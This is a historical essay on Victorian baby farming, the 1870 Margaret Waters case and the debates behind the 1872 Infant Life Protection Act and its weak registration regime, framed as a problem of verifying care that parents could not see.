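# Victorian baby-farming and the Infant Life Protection Acts: what registration and inspection can verify about unseen care, and the lessons for auditing AI deployers

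## Paid infant care before 1872 and why mothers could not check it

Baby farming was a hostile Victorian name for taking in other people's infants for pay, whether the care was good, negligent or murderous. The phrase first appeared in print in 1867, in the *British Medical Journal*, though the practice was much older. After a run of scandals, Parliament passed the Infant Life Protection Act of 1872, which required some carers to register their names and houses. Under later Acts, inspectors visited them. The underlying problem was that a parent could not watch the care she was paying for. Regulators now face a similar problem with organisations that deploy AI models built by other companies.

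Domestic servants had the clearest reason to need a paid carer. Service was the most common work for women at several points in the century, and Elkin (2022) notes in *Childcare and Criminality* that servants had to stay single and childless. A servant with a baby risked losing her job and probably her home. Factory workers in the north, married and unmarried, needed someone to look after their children during shifts. Better-off families also paid for infant care, mostly to hide a birth.

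The law offered an unmarried mother little money. Before 1834 the man whom the parish recognised as the father had to support the child, and he paid the mother directly. The New Poor Law of that year cut this support to discourage illegitimate births. From 1844 a mother could take the father before the magistrates herself, but she had to back up her word with other evidence in open court, and after the first weeks the magistrates could order no more than 2s 6d a week. Pearman (2017), in *Bastards, Baby Farmers, and Social Control in Victorian Britain*, argues that these rules did not deter women from having children and only removed the practical help that might have let them keep the children they had.

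That left the workhouse, which separated mothers from their babies. In 1869 an inquest looked into the death of a fifteen-month-old girl in the babies' ward of St Luke's Workhouse in London. A paid inmate and a young woman whom the papers described as a lunatic were looking after her and eighteen others. The Foundling Hospital, London's charity for illegitimate children, accepted a child only if the mother could show she had a good chance of returning to respectable work.

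Mary Anne Johnson, a paper-bag maker, paid a carer instead. She earned 7s a week and owed 5s to a Mrs Thorne for keeping her son Alfred. The father, a soldier, paid nothing, and a full maintenance order against him would have covered only half the fee. Alfred died from want of care. At the inquest in 1867, Johnson said she had sometimes lived on a penny roll. The jury sympathised with her and asked for baby farming to be regulated.

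### The forms of care

Victorians used the term "baby farming" for several arrangements, which differed most in how often the mother saw her child. A mother using day care collected her child every evening and could see whether it was clean and gaining weight. In weekly nursing, the child lived with the carer and the mother paid by the week. She could visit if she had the time and the fare. Payment stopped if the child died or left, so the carer had a reason to keep it alive, but none to keep it especially well.

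A premium was a lump sum paid to a carer for taking a child for good. People called this "adoption", but adoption had no legal force in England until 1926, so a carer who had grown fond of the child had no right to keep it. Nobody recorded the transfer, so a mother who changed her mind had no document to trace the child by. James Greenwood, a journalist who investigated the trade in 1869, put the usual premium at about £15 and thought that the father very often paid it. By 1890 the campaigner Benjamin Waugh was reporting premiums from £5 for servants to £200 for "genteel people".

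Many children entered the trade through a lying-in house, a private maternity home where a woman could give birth in secret. These houses were at the expensive end of the trade. A confinement cost about £50 around 1870, and the *British Medical Journal*'s investigators described clean rooms with bright fires and pianos. The midwife who ran the house could also find a place for the baby. An investigator who had posed as an expectant mother, and who signed herself "AB" in *The Times* in 1870, reported that one midwife advised her not to see the child at all, so that she would not feel its loss.

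Go-betweens further separated the mother from whoever cared for her child. A respectable-looking woman would advertise for a child, collect it, often by rail, and pay someone else less than she had received to take it. *Baby-Farming*, Waugh's 1890 account of the trade, describes a house that held a dead infant's memorial card, with a pious motto, supplied for the procurer who had sent the child. Nobody in the house knew who the mother was.

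Pearman describes the trade as a loose industry with three branches: lying-in houses, procurers and foster homes. Elkin finds that too tidy because plenty of women gave birth alone and dealt directly with a carer, and Pearman herself says that the branches overlapped. The trade's newspaper advertisements are also hard to interpret. Stuart-Bennett (2019), in *Modernity and 'Baby-Farming'*, objects that historians have built their picture of baby farming from a handful of newsworthy cases, and argues that most adoption advertisements were an ordinary part of life. A murderer's advertisement and an honest woman's used much the same words, so anyone answering one had trouble telling which kind it was.

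### What the mother could not see

Economists call a person who hands a task to someone else and bears the result the principal, and the person or organisation that does the task the agent. Here the principal was usually the mother and the agent was the carer. These terms fit imperfectly, because sometimes a father or grandfather made the bargain and paid, and in every case the infant, who had no part in the agreement, bore the result most.

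Once such a bargain is struck, the agent may behave badly because the principal is not there to see. This problem is called hidden conduct, or moral hazard. The agent may also have been the wrong person from the start, and the principal could not tell, which is called hidden type, or adverse selection.

Infant care was close to a worst case of hidden conduct, because a baby cannot complain of hunger as an older child can, and the state of its body is ambiguous evidence. *Infant death, child care and the state* (Arnot, 1994) describes a case that the *British Medical Journal* investigated in 1868. A boy could walk and was in reasonable health when he went to a carer at fourteen months. Perhaps eighteen months later he could no longer walk, and a fall into the fire had burnt off the ends of four fingers. Anyone could see that something had gone wrong, but it was much harder to tell whether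 the cause was cruelty, bad food or one terrible accident.

A death was not clear evidence of neglect either, because so many infants died under honest care. The Spectator of 1 October 1870 gave the average death rate among babies "brought up by hand", meaning without breast milk, as thirty per cent. If three in ten of these babies died even with a carer who was doing her best, one death was weak evidence against her. Six deaths in a row in the same house would have been strong evidence, but each mother knew only about her own child, and nobody was counting the others.

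Many mothers also had reason not to ask questions, because they had paid to keep the birth secret from employers, neighbours or a future husband. This made it hard for them to check references, visit the carer or go to the police. Advertisers often withheld their address and met clients at railway stations, which protected both sides but left the mother without an address where she could check on her child.

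A mother could not reliably tell a good carer from a bad one, and the price did not settle the question. A carer who meant to raise a child to working age on a single payment needed a large one. A carer who expected the child to be dead in a month could ask for very little, so the cheapest offers of adoption, the only ones a servant could afford, were likely to include the worst carers. A high price was no safeguard either, since anyone could ask for one. Carers, in turn, could not be sure that a mother would keep paying. In 1891 a Bristol court returned a child to a mother who had paid weekly for a while and then disappeared, leaving the carer to bring it up for seven years.

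All of this supposes that the parent wanted the child to live, and some may not have. A New Zealand editorial of December 1870, archived in Papers Past, claimed that parents gave their children no more thought once they had paid the fee, and *The Times* called such parents "no better than accomplices". But the carers who murdered children went to great trouble to invent kind husbands and comfortable homes, which they would hardly have needed to do if parents generally wanted their children dead. Such stories would also have suited parents who preferred not to know, and we can no longer tell which parents were deceived and which chose not to ask.

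When a parent wanted the child gone, better information for the parent would not have protected the child, because the carer was doing as the parent wished. Protection had to come from a third party acting for the child, and before 1872 no public body had that job until a child died or someone complained.

### Margaret Waters, 1870

Margaret Waters was a widow of thirty-five whose collar-making business had failed. By 1870 she and her sister, Sarah Ellis, were taking in children in Brixton, south London, and advertising for more. One of their advertisements in *Lloyd's Weekly* appeared to come from a respectable couple who wished to adopt, and in May a musician named Robert Cowen answered it. His seventeen-year-old daughter, Janet, had given birth in a lying-in house after the husband of a woman she had been staying with "outraged" her, the reports' word for rape.

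Waters met Cowen posing as Mrs Willis, a childless woman who had been married for thirteen years. On 17 May she took the baby, John, who was then healthy, according to The Spectator. Cowen offered her £2, which she refused until he pressed it on her. She said the advertisement mentioned a sum only to keep down the number of applicants. The Spectator thought her reluctance was well suited to convincing Cowen that she was sincere, because if he had known he was paying a premium, he would have had to ask himself how she made a profit. Her apparent indifference to money was the only evidence he had of her character, and she had faked it.

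A doctor came to the house and saw John, who had diarrhoea and sickness. The doctor called twice more while John was wasting away, and each time the household said the boy was better and did not bring him out. A servant girl later said that the sisters always put the children out of the way when anyone was coming.

Meanwhile Sergeant Richard Relf of the Metropolitan Police was investigating why dead infants kept turning up in the streets of Brixton, eighteen by the London Museum's count. He started with the lying-in houses, perhaps helped by an anonymous letter, and answered an adoption advertisement himself. Ellis met him at a railway station under the name "Mrs Oliver". Cowen, who had gone with Relf, recognised her dress as the one Mrs Willis had worn. Relf followed Ellis home, and the next day, 11 June, he and Cowen entered the house.

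Accounts of the number of children in the house vary from nine to eleven. Five, whose parents paid a weekly allowance, were in fair health, had enough to eat and ran about in the open air. The "adopted" infants lay huddled on a sofa in foul, wet clothes. Relf testified that they "did not appear to have power to cry". Cowen could recognise his grandson John only by the hair. When he accused Waters of murdering the boy, she answered that he had given her only £2 for its keep. A bottle in the house smelled of laudanum, an opium mixture commonly used to quieten babies. Four of the nine children who went to the workhouse died, and John Cowen died on 24 June. The Spectator had reported that Waters admitted at the first hearing to adopting forty children in four years and could not explain where they were.

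The difference in health between the weekly children and the adopted ones is the most damning fact in the case. The same two women kept both groups under one roof, and the weekly children, whose deaths would have cost them money, were well. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the weekly children were also older, and so past the most dangerous months for a baby without breast milk. The Spectator conceded this but had no doubt that Waters was guilty.

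The trial at the Old Bailey opened on 21 September before the Lord Chief Baron, Sir Fitzroy Kelly, and lasted three days. The jury had to decide whether Waters had starved John Cowen on purpose or whether he had died of the ordinary illnesses of hand-fed infants. Kelly told them that other deaths in the house could not make her guilty of this one, but that they could consider how she had treated the other children when judging whether this death was natural. This was orthodox law, but it limited the use of the pattern across many children, the only evidence that could easily distinguish a murderer from an unlucky nurse. Kelly stopped the murder case against Ellis, who pleaded guilty to obtaining money by false pretences and was sentenced to eighteen months. The jury convicted Waters after forty-five minutes.

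Doubts about the verdict soon emerged. Waters's solicitor found jurors who had not believed she committed wilful murder, and Arnot reports a note on the Home Office file suggesting that two more had expressed unhappiness with the verdict. A doctor wrote that he would have trusted Waters with his own children. One of her brothers took the judge, Kelly, some corroboration of her claim to have hired a wet-nurse for John. According to *Execution of Margaret Waters* (1871), a press report in Papers Past, the brother said afterwards that Kelly thought it would have had a very great effect on the jury, though this is the brother's account of a private conversation. The Home Secretary found no ground for mercy.

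In a written statement to the prison chaplain, Waters admitted deceiving her clients and leaving five bodies in the roads. She said the children had died of thrush and convulsions, and that she had left the first body there because she feared an inquest. She denied murder and ever giving laudanum. She was hanged at Horsemonger Lane gaol on 11 October. The *Illustrated Police News* found it hard to avoid concluding that the hanging was "legally wrong though morally right".

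The house was exposed by corpses found in the street and a policeman who posed as a customer, not by a parent's suspicion. After the arrests, several women came to the police court to ask where their children were. The magistrate remarked that people who could part with their children in that way did not deserve much consideration.

### How much of it was killing

Historians disagree about how typical Waters was, and partly about what kind of carer she was. Hinks (2008) asks whether a carer intended to do her best but failed because of poverty and the frailty of infants without breast milk, or whether she starved them slowly to get the most out of the fee.

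Historians disagree about how far baby farming was criminal. Lionel Rose's *Massacre of the Innocents* (1986) takes one of the extreme positions, and Pearman reads him as believing that all baby farmers committed infanticide. George Behlmer, who wrote on the Victorian campaigns against child abuse, recognised that some reformers were self-interested, but Elkin reads him as still treating the trade as wholly criminal. In 2001 Ruth Homrighaus defined baby farming as a form of infanticide by hired nurses, while also describing Waters as the victim of a moral panic, but her later doctoral thesis allowed that some carers were benevolent. Arnot calls Waters "a sort of scapegoat for all infant death". Pearman complains that Arnot nonetheless ties the trade to murder, whereas Elkin cites the same article for the view that most carers did what they could.

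Pearman argues that baby farming was a complex set of practices and that not every carer was malevolent. She acknowledges that the surviving evidence comes mainly from murder cases. Elkin goes further and calls the trade mostly honest. She counts eight women whom British courts sent to be hanged for the deaths of "adopted" children, from Waters in 1870 to Rhoda Willis in 1907.

Eight is a small number for a trade that advertised across the country for decades, and Elkin and Stuart-Bennett are surely right that trials make a bad sample, since a carer who raised a child decently left almost no record. The convictions are also a poor guide to the number of killings, because coroners lacked the money to employ investigators and a starved infant could look much like one with chronic diarrhoea. Eight is therefore only a minimum for the number of murderers. "Predominantly honest" is likely enough,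 but it is a judgement about carers whom hardly anyone observed.

Death rates do not show how many farmed infants were murdered either. Hinks cites an estimate by Harry Hendrick that as many as 70 per cent of farmed infants may have died. Even if that is right, the excess over The Spectator's 30 per cent cannot all be counted as murder, because these infants were poorer than most and some arrived already ill. Greenwood claimed that adopters preferred a sickly child because its death would raise fewer questions. Institutions were not clearly safer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baby Farming*, the historian Linda Gordon found that babies in orphan asylums were as likely to die as those with baby farmers.

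Inquests of the time had the same difficulty. In 1868 a coroner at Deptford examined the death of a child in the care of a Mrs Billups, a midwife who was at first too drunk to give evidence. The child had died shortly after a bath, with water in its lungs that she could not explain. Other children had also died in her care. The coroner found no evidence of violence and directed the jury to return an open verdict.

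## The 1871 bill, its opponents and the 1872 Act

Four months after Margaret Waters was hanged, William Charley, MP for Salford, asked the Home Secretary, Henry Bruce, whether the government would bring in a bill to protect infant life. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Bruce could not promise one soon and invited Charley to introduce his own. Charley did so on 21 February 1871, supported by William Brewer, a physician, and Lyon Playfair, a chemist. They were acting for the Infant Life Protection Society, which had grown out of a London medical society's inquiry into baby farming.

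The 1871 bill went much further than the 1872 Act. According to Pearman, anyone who took in a child under six, even as a wet-nurse, would have needed a yearly licence from a justice of the peace. Applicants would have had to produce a certificate of good character from a justice, clergyman, minister or doctor, and show that they had the money, food and lodging to look after a child. Taking a child without a licence could have meant six months in prison or a fine.

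The licence tested whether the carer seemed suitable. To check how she treated the children, the bill relied on the Poor Law medical officer, a doctor employed by the local Poor Law authority. He would register every child in her house, keep its birth certificate, inspect it in person and report in writing on its health each quarter. If a child died, the coroner would have to hold an inquest, and nobody could bury the body without the coroner's certificate. An officer with a list of names and a duty to see each child would have been harder to put off than the doctor who called on Waters.

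The 1871 bill exempted relatives, legal guardians, boarding schools, public orphanages, people in charge of pauper children and anyone looking after a child whose parents lived abroad. *Infant death, child care and the state* also lists care lasting less than 24 hours, which is hard to reconcile with Charley's later statement that the bill had included day nurseries. Pearman reads the list as evidence that Charley was aiming at the working class, since the bill did not apply to families in India or parents who used boarding schools.

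The President of the Poor Law Board told the bill's promoters that he saw grave objections to licensing every woman who nursed a child to catch the bad ones. *The Lancet*, a medical weekly, called compulsory licences and monthly visits from the parish doctor "simply preposterous", in a passage that the *Women's Suffrage Journal* reprinted that May. *The Lancet* did want some inspection, and proposed giving medical officers of health a discretionary power to watch the baby farms in their districts. This would have spared most honest carers, but an officer could have used the power only on houses he already knew about.

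The government meant to oppose the bill, so on 5 May Charley settled for a select committee, a group of members who would take evidence and report. According to Hansard, Bruce told the House that ministers had outlined several versions of a measure and had no confidence in any of them. Charley withdrew the bill in July.

### What the select committee heard

The committee had seventeen members and was chaired by Spencer Walpole, a former Home Secretary. It sat for thirteen days and heard twenty witnesses, two of them women. Most were doctors, police officers, Poor Law officials and people who ran charities. Pearman points out that the committee heard from nobody who might have given a child to a baby farmer.

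The witnesses disagreed about how common the trade was. Sergeant Relf described the Waters house again, and Charles Cameron, a journalist, had sent agents into baby farms in Scotland and found much the same business there. Edward Herford, the Manchester coroner, saw no need for a law in Lancashire, although a notorious carer had appeared before the Manchester magistrates that March. Two doctors from Manchester and Salford said that factory workers there mostly used day care and took their children home at night. Daniel Cooper, secretary of a society that helped "fallen" women, denied that the trade existed, and the committee asked him about it repeatedly.

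There was more agreement about money. The usual weekly fee was 2s 6d, the same as the limit on a father's maintenance payments. Jane Dean Main, who ran a refuge for deserted mothers, said she never paid a nurse less than 5s. Charles West, physician to the Hospital for Sick Children, testified that 2s 6d would not feed a child in London. This complicates any scheme of inspection, because a visitor might find an underfed baby whose nurse was spending the whole fee on it.

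The report made four recommendations:

- compulsory registration of births and deaths
- police registration and supervision of lying-in houses
- licences for people who took in two or more infants under one year old, for pay and for longer than a day
- voluntary registration for other nurses

The Spectator explained that this was meant to let the police trace each child from birth to nursery, which would make killing babies as a trade much more dangerous. It saw that enforcement would be difficult, but the police thought they could at least make a nurse account for the number of children in her charge.

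The committee did not recommend inspecting carers' homes, though most of the witnesses had wanted some kind of supervision. Pearman finds no clear explanation for the choice. Brewer, who had sat on the committee, told the Commons the following year that its members had limited the scheme because they feared strict rules would lead more mothers to kill their infants themselves.

### The case against inspecting homes

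The most thorough opposition came from women campaigning for the vote. *Infant mortality* (1871), a pamphlet from the Committee for Amending the Law in Points Wherein it is Injurious to Women, attacked Charley's bill. The committee had grown out of the Manchester branch of the National Society for Women's Suffrage, which Lydia Becker led. Its members were also fighting the Contagious Diseases Acts, which allowed compulsory medical examination of women whom the police suspected of being prostitutes, so they had reason to be wary of giving officials new powers over poor women.

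According to Pearman, the bill's opponents argued that the ordinary carer was a neighbour who minded another woman's baby to eke out a living, by a private arrangement that was no business of the state. Licensing would burden her in order to catch somebody quite different. It would also burden the mother, who could not go out to service unless she found a licensed nurse. The pamphlet suggested that the "ladies of England" would soon object if the rule cost them their servants. Ratepayers would have to pay for more "officialism, police interference, and espionage". The committee worried less about these inspectors than about the state being given control of one department of private life after another. It wanted the law to punish people who had given children to incompetent carers, and otherwise not to interfere.

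Becker's Women's Suffrage Journal had also criticised the authorities who would do the inspecting. In November 1870 it reported an inquest on Mark Stevenson, who had died at five weeks old. The Bethnal Green workhouse had allowed him a pint of milk a day, and a doctor testified that this was too little and that he had probably starved from birth. The journal asked how the workhouse's conduct differed from what Waters was hanged for. A few months later Charley proposed that the Poor Law authorities, who ran the workhouses, should inspect other people's care.

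The journal also said the law would frighten off good nurses. In September 1872 it gave the example of Annie Wheeler, whom a magistrate had committed for trial for manslaughter after a five-week-old baby died in her care. The baby had been tiny when it arrived, Wheeler had fed it properly and called in a surgeon, and another child in her house was thriving. The grand jury threw the case out. The journal argued that the sicker a baby was, the more dangerous it was for a woman to take it in, so the infants most in need of a careful nurse would find it hardest to get one. This is a good point, but Wheeler was accused under the ordinary law of manslaughter and would have run the same risk without any Infant Life Protection Act.

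The objection about neighbours seems to me the strongest part of the women's case. I think their own remedy is the weakest part because, as Pearman notes, they never explained how the state would detect an incompetent carer. Punishment after the event was also difficult because coroners had long struggled to tell starvation from illness.

Cooper objected that inspection would threaten mothers' secrecy. He told the committee that a mother might care more for her reputation than for her child's health, and most of the women his society helped were servants, who could lose their jobs if they were found out. Officials who visited a nurse might learn whose children she had. A mother who feared this would avoid the respectable, inspected nurse and look for one whom no official knew, so inspection could send some infants to worse homes. Some witnesses preferred volunteer lady visitors to officials,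 but Cooper thought that mothers would regard the ladies as spies too, and called their visits an "impertinent interference". He knew the mothers well, but he was less reliable on how the trade would respond because he did not believe the trade existed.

Joseph Henley, the member for Oxfordshire, made the gravest objection when the second bill came before the Commons in March 1872. He said that any regulation would make care more expensive for the mother, who already earned very little because only employers offering low wages would take a woman who had lost her reputation. Some mothers who could no longer afford a nurse would get rid of the child, he argued, so a law meant to save infants would lead to their deaths. He added that a man who married such a woman became liable for her earlier children, which gave the couple a further motive.

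Each step of this argument is plausible, but the conclusion depends on how much the price rose, and Henley gave no figure. The promoters had dropped the licence fee, so the price could rise only if nurses left the trade or charged more for the trouble. But the promoters could hardly dismiss the danger, because Brewer admitted that fear of infanticide had already made the committee cautious.

### The case for inspecting them

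Ernest Hart, who spoke for the *British Medical Journal*'s campaign, wanted medical officers to visit the houses with help from local committees of ladies. He described the doctors as "medical detectives who would put in action the police detectives". He thought such a visit would have uncovered the Waters household. It might have, but Waters hid the adopted infants from callers, so a visitor would have needed to know how many children to ask for. Under Charley's first bill the visitor would have had that number, because the bill required a record of every child as well as a visit.

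Alfred Wiltshire, another doctor, expected visits to help even when nobody had committed a crime, because a medical man could teach nurses how to feed a baby. Playfair later told the Commons that hired nurses very often fed infants oatmeal gruel, which a young baby cannot digest, and then gave opiates to quiet the hungry child. He believed that ignorance killed far more infants than criminal neglect did. If he was right, teaching nurses was a better reason for inspection than detecting neglect, and it did not require surprise visits.

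John Curgenven, a doctor and one of the society's leading campaigners, answered the claim that a home was private by saying that a woman who nursed children for money had entered a trade and should keep to its rules. William Farr, the government's chief statistician of births and deaths, compared large baby farms with public houses, lodging houses and factories, all of which the law already regulated. This is a fair answer for somebody like Waters, who advertised for customers, but much less convincing for a woman with one neighbour's baby in the kitchen. The argument therefore turned to where a favour ended and a business began.

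The promoters' favourite comparison was between infants and lunatics. The state already provided for doctors to supervise people it classed as insane, because they could not protect themselves. An infant was just as helpless, and Charley suggested to one witness that it had the same claim on the state. Curgenven and Playfair both added that a child, unlike most lunatics as they saw them, might grow up to be useful. The comparison shows that Parliament had no fixed objection to inspecting care, but not that inspecting nurses would be practicable. An asylum was a known building with patients on its books, whereas a nurse might take in a baby and be living in another street a month later.

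Charley had one statistic in support of inspection. He told the Commons in May 1871 that between 60 and 90 per cent of nursed infants died in France generally, but only 20 per cent in Lyons, where inspectors visited the nurseries. He did not say where the numbers came from, how old the children were or whether the Lyons nurseries took the same kind of child. A difference that large would be worth investigating, but we can infer little from it about the effect of inspection.

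### The second reading, 6 March 1872

Charley, Brewer and Playfair introduced a new bill in February 1872. It covered only people who took in two or more infants under one year old for longer than a day. It dropped the visits but kept the yearly licence and the certificate, which now had to show that both the carer and the house were fit. The carer had to record each infant in a book, but nobody could inspect the book without an order from a justice, which partly addressed Cooper's worry about secrecy.

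Hansard reports that at the second reading Charley explained that the promoters had made concessions to secure unanimity. Jacob Bright, whose wife was a leading member of the women's committee, had objected to any interference with day nurseries. George Melly had objected to licensing women who took one infant at a time. The public health department that would have supplied the inspectors was being reorganised, and a bill without inspectors needed no public money. Playfair said more bluntly that the promoters had wanted inspection, had left it out unwillingly, and could not have carried the bill with it included.

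The bill's sponsors may have conceded too much. Most of the members who spoke wanted a stricter bill. Robert Hurst complained that people could easily evade every clause, and Walpole thought the registration clauses weak. But Bright and Melly might well have opposed a stronger bill, so the quiet debate does not prove that one would have passed. Arthur Kinnaird thought the House could tighten the rules once it had accepted the principle.

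The promoters knew the risk of exempting women who took in only one infant. Brewer told the House that such a woman could be as dangerous as one with several, since she could get rid of one child at a time without arousing suspicion. He said that some of these women had lost infants so quickly that local doctors and clergymen became alarmed. He still defended the exemption, because many innocent women took in a single child out of poverty and a group of benevolent ladies had pressed the promoters not to interfere with them.

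Donald Dalrymple wanted Parliament to make lump-sum payments illegal. He said a lump sum almost certainly implied the death of the child, whereas a weekly or monthly payment kept it alive and in decent condition. The contrast between the two groups of children in Waters's house supported his argument. Brewer agreed that a lump sum was a serious temptation and that anyone who accepted too small a sum showed a criminal intention. But he would not forbid lump sums, because a carer would then have no security if the child's guardian went abroad or moved far away.

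Brewer had identified a real difficulty, but a third party could have held the money and paid it out weekly. Nobody in the debate suggested this. Dalrymple had also overstated the protection that weekly payment gave. Pearman mentions Frances Rogers, a Manchester carer who received a sentence of twenty years' penal servitude over infants for whom she was paid 5s a week.

Hurst wanted to punish mothers who used unlicensed carers. Brewer replied that this would usually be unjust, since poverty forced many mothers to place their children with nurses, and many nurses treated the children tenderly. Henry Winterbotham, speaking for the government, did not oppose the bill but had little faith in it. He feared that it would drive criminal nurses into greater secrecy and perhaps give them stronger motives for crime.

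Playfair gave the clearest account of how a register might work without visits. The carer would have to report each death to the coroner. If one nursing establishment had a succession of inquests, the public would notice, and an incompetent woman would lose her place on the register. These reports would have brought together deaths that individual mothers could not count. Under the bill, however, a coroner could skip the inquest if a doctor certified that the child had died of natural causes. Dalrymple warned that doctors often described deaths from too little food or small doses of opiates as natural. A careless certificate could therefore keep a suspicious death out of the inquests Playfair was relying on.

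### The mortality figures

Walpole told the House that 15 or 16 per cent of infants died even in the most favourable circumstances, and that the rate doubled as soon as a child passed from its mother to a strange nurse. He put the rate among illegitimate children at 40 or 50 per cent in comparatively good homes and 80 or even 90 per cent in worse ones. Playfair put the rate for all illegitimate infants at about 60 per cent, reckoning that 30,000 of the 50,000 born each year died before their first birthday.

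These numbers had a very weak basis. Registration of births and deaths was not compulsory in England, as Charley reminded the House, and Farr had complained to the committee about the lack of statistics. Suppose that 100 illegitimate children were born in a parish, mothers registered 80 of the births, and 40 of the children died. If all the deaths were registered, the recorded death rate would be 50 per cent when the true rate was 40. Unregistered deaths would lower the recorded rate. No official list showed which infants were with paid nurses or which nurses were good. Walpole did not explain how anyone had sorted the homes into better and worse, and if the sorting depended partly on how many children had died, the result was circular.

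Walpole's doubled rate for nursed children matches the 30 per cent The Spectator gave for hand-fed babies in 1870, but both figures may have come from the same medical campaigners.

Charley had used even higher figures in 1871. He quoted death rates among illegitimate children of 46, 53, 87, 93 and 96 per cent in various parishes, and said that two-thirds were put out to nurse. If 96 of every 100 children died in the last parish and a third had never gone to a nurse, at least 88 per cent of that third must have died, even if every nursed child died too. Paid care can't have been the main difference there. Either something else was killing almost every illegitimate child, or the figure was wrong.

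Parliament could reasonably believe that illegitimate infants died far more often than others. But it needed to know how many of those deaths a better nurse would have prevented, and the figures could not show that.

### What the Act required

Hansard records that the Infant Life Protection Act received Royal Assent on 25 July 1872. It applied in England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland. The first bill had set an age limit of six years, and both bills had provided for a licence from the justices. The final Act replaced the licence with a register run by local authorities.

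| | 1871 bill | Bill debated in March 1872 | 1872 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Any child under six | Two or more infants under one, for longer than a day | Two or more infants under one, for longer than 24 hours |
| Permission | Yearly licence from a justice | Yearly licence from a justice | Yearly registration with the local authority |
| Visits | Medical officer inspects each child and reports quarterly | None | None |
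| After a death | Inquest | Notice to the coroner within 24 hours; inquest unless a doctor certifies natural causes | Notice to the coroner; inquest unless a doctor's certificate satisfies him |
| Maximum penalty | Six months or a fine | Six months | Six months or £5 |

The Act did not apply to relatives and guardians, to institutions for the care of infants, or to people nursing pauper children under the Poor Law. Registration was free. The local authority could refuse to register a carer unless it was satisfied that she and her house were suitable. It could also strike her off if somebody proved "to the satisfaction of the local authority" that she had been guilty of serious neglect or that the house had become unfit.

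The Act gave nobody a right to enter a house to look for proof that it was unfit, and Pearman remarks that it is unclear how anyone was supposed to show this. A local authority could examine a carer when she applied, but after that it depended on coroners, neighbours and the police to tell it how she was behaving. It also had to pay for the work out of the local rates. It received any fines, but at a maximum of £5 they were unlikely to cover much.

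Charley carried a companion measure that summer, which raised the maximum a magistrate could order a father to pay from 2s 6d to 5s a week, the sum Main had said a decent nurse cost. Compulsory registration of births took longer. Playfair had told the House that passing the infant life bill would perhaps be useless without it, because the authorities could not trace a child whose birth had not been recorded. A registration bill came before the Commons in the same session, failed in July 1873, and had to be reintroduced in 1874.

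## A register without a right of entry, 1872–1896

The Infant Life Protection Act of 1872 did not provide adequately for inspection, because it gave nobody a right to enter a carer's house. In May 1873, less than a year after the Act became law, the Metropolitan Board of Works asked the government to strengthen it. The Board oversaw London's major public works, and the Act also required it to keep the capital's register of paid carers. Henry Bruce, then Home Secretary, replied that the law already made ample provision for inspection and enforcement. The Board tried again in 1877 and got much the same answer from Richard Cross, then Home Secretary. The Home Office's advice was to "make the present law known".

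Samuel Babey became London's inspector in 1878. He found that very little had been done, and that only six carers had registered in six years. The London County Council replaced the Board in 1889. By the spring of 1896, when a House of Lords committee took evidence, the county had 41 registered houses, and Babey had a colleague, Isabel Smith, who also enforced the Shop Hours Act.

Alfred Spencer, who ran the council department responsible, told the Lords that 24 women had lost their places on the register for maltreating infants and that there had been no prosecutions under the Act. He may have meant only prosecutions by the council, because in February 1890 the *Morning Post* reported a £5 fine for Margaret Adams, an unregistered carer who had two infants in terrible condition. Adams said she was not a baby farmer because she made no profit.

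### What Babey's visits could find

Babey called on the registered houses even though the Act did not provide for visits. He told a Commons select committee in 1890 that the children there tended to be well kept. He also said he had no right to enter if a householder refused.

His good reports have several possible explanations. The council asked applicants for certificates of good character, which the Act did not require, and this may have kept out some bad carers. The visits may have made registered carers more careful, since they could lose their registration and with it the right to keep several infants at once. Bad carers may also have never applied, as Smith thought. She told the Lords that a woman who knew "her house and methods will not bear investigation" kept no more than one infant under a year old, so that she did not have to register.

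To tell these explanations apart, Babey would have needed to compare the registered houses with similar unregistered ones, which he also had no right to enter. Clifford Luxmoore Drew, a coroner, said that deaths in homes that kept one infant at a time were largely due to starvation and neglect. But a coroner heard about a home only when a child died in it, and Babey mostly saw carers who had volunteered to be seen, so neither man could describe the ordinary unregistered carer.

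The 24 removals are better evidence that the register did some good, because they show that the authorities found maltreatment among registered carers and acted on it. We cannot tell from Spencer's figure whether they learned of it from a visit, a neighbour or an inquest. Removal was also a weak penalty. A woman who had lost her registration could still lawfully take in one infant at a time, and Babey would then have had less reason to visit her.

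A visitor could miss the most important fact about a house even when the occupants welcomed him. In February 1877 an MP named Whalley asked Cross about a Roman Catholic orphanage in Carlisle Place, Westminster, where he said official infant mortality was 98 per cent. The orphanage was a charity and not subject to public inspection. According to Hansard, Cross replied that he had already had a government inspector sent, and that the women in charge had shown the inspector round and he had made some recommendations. The local sanitary authority had also sent its medical officer, who could not "speak too highly of the general cleanliness" of the place or of the women's devotion.

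Whalley's question was aimed at Catholic institutions, so his figure needs some caution, but Cross did not dispute it. In the orphanage's defence, Cross said that half of the children would have died if it had not taken them in. If both figures were right, the orphanage made the children's chances worse, since nearly all of them died there. Cross did mention a likely cause, saying doctors thought that keeping too many infants together raised the death rate. A visitor can see clean floors and kind nurses in an afternoon, but somebody has to count admissions and deaths over months to find out that almost every infant dies.

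### How much of the trade the register covered

The *British Medical Journal* tried to measure the Act's coverage, the share of paid placements that the authorities knew about. Its *Report on the Baby-Farming System and Its Evils*, published in 1896 as part of a campaign for a stronger law, counted 38 registered houses in London. A few weeks later, the Lords heard the figure of 41. In 1894 the inspectors knew of 121 infants under one year old in registered houses and 275 in unregistered ones, so even among the infants they knew about, more than two-thirds were outside the register.

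The journal compared these 396 infants with the 4,934 illegitimate births in London that year and concluded that the inspectors knew of roughly 8 per cent of illegitimate children. The Act's coverage should be measured against infants put out to nurse, and many illegitimate children stayed with their mothers or died before anyone could place them. If two-thirds went out to nurse, as William Charley had claimed in 1871, the inspectors knew of about 12 per cent of the nursed infants, and under 4 per cent were in registered houses. If only one-third did, the figures rise to 24 and 7 per cent. Some nursed infants were legitimate, which would lower the percentages. Nobody knew how many infants were in paid care, so nobody could calculate the true figure, but on any of these assumptions the register missed the great majority.

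Hardly any houses were registered outside London. The journal wrote to chief constables, and 29 of them replied in whole or in part. Their towns had two registered houses, one in Manchester and one in Bath. The other 27 towns had about 5,000 illegitimate births in 1894, including 435 in Leeds, where the medical officer of health thought there was "really nothing in Leeds to register". The Leeds police had looked into the Act some years earlier, found little to supervise and dropped the inquiry.

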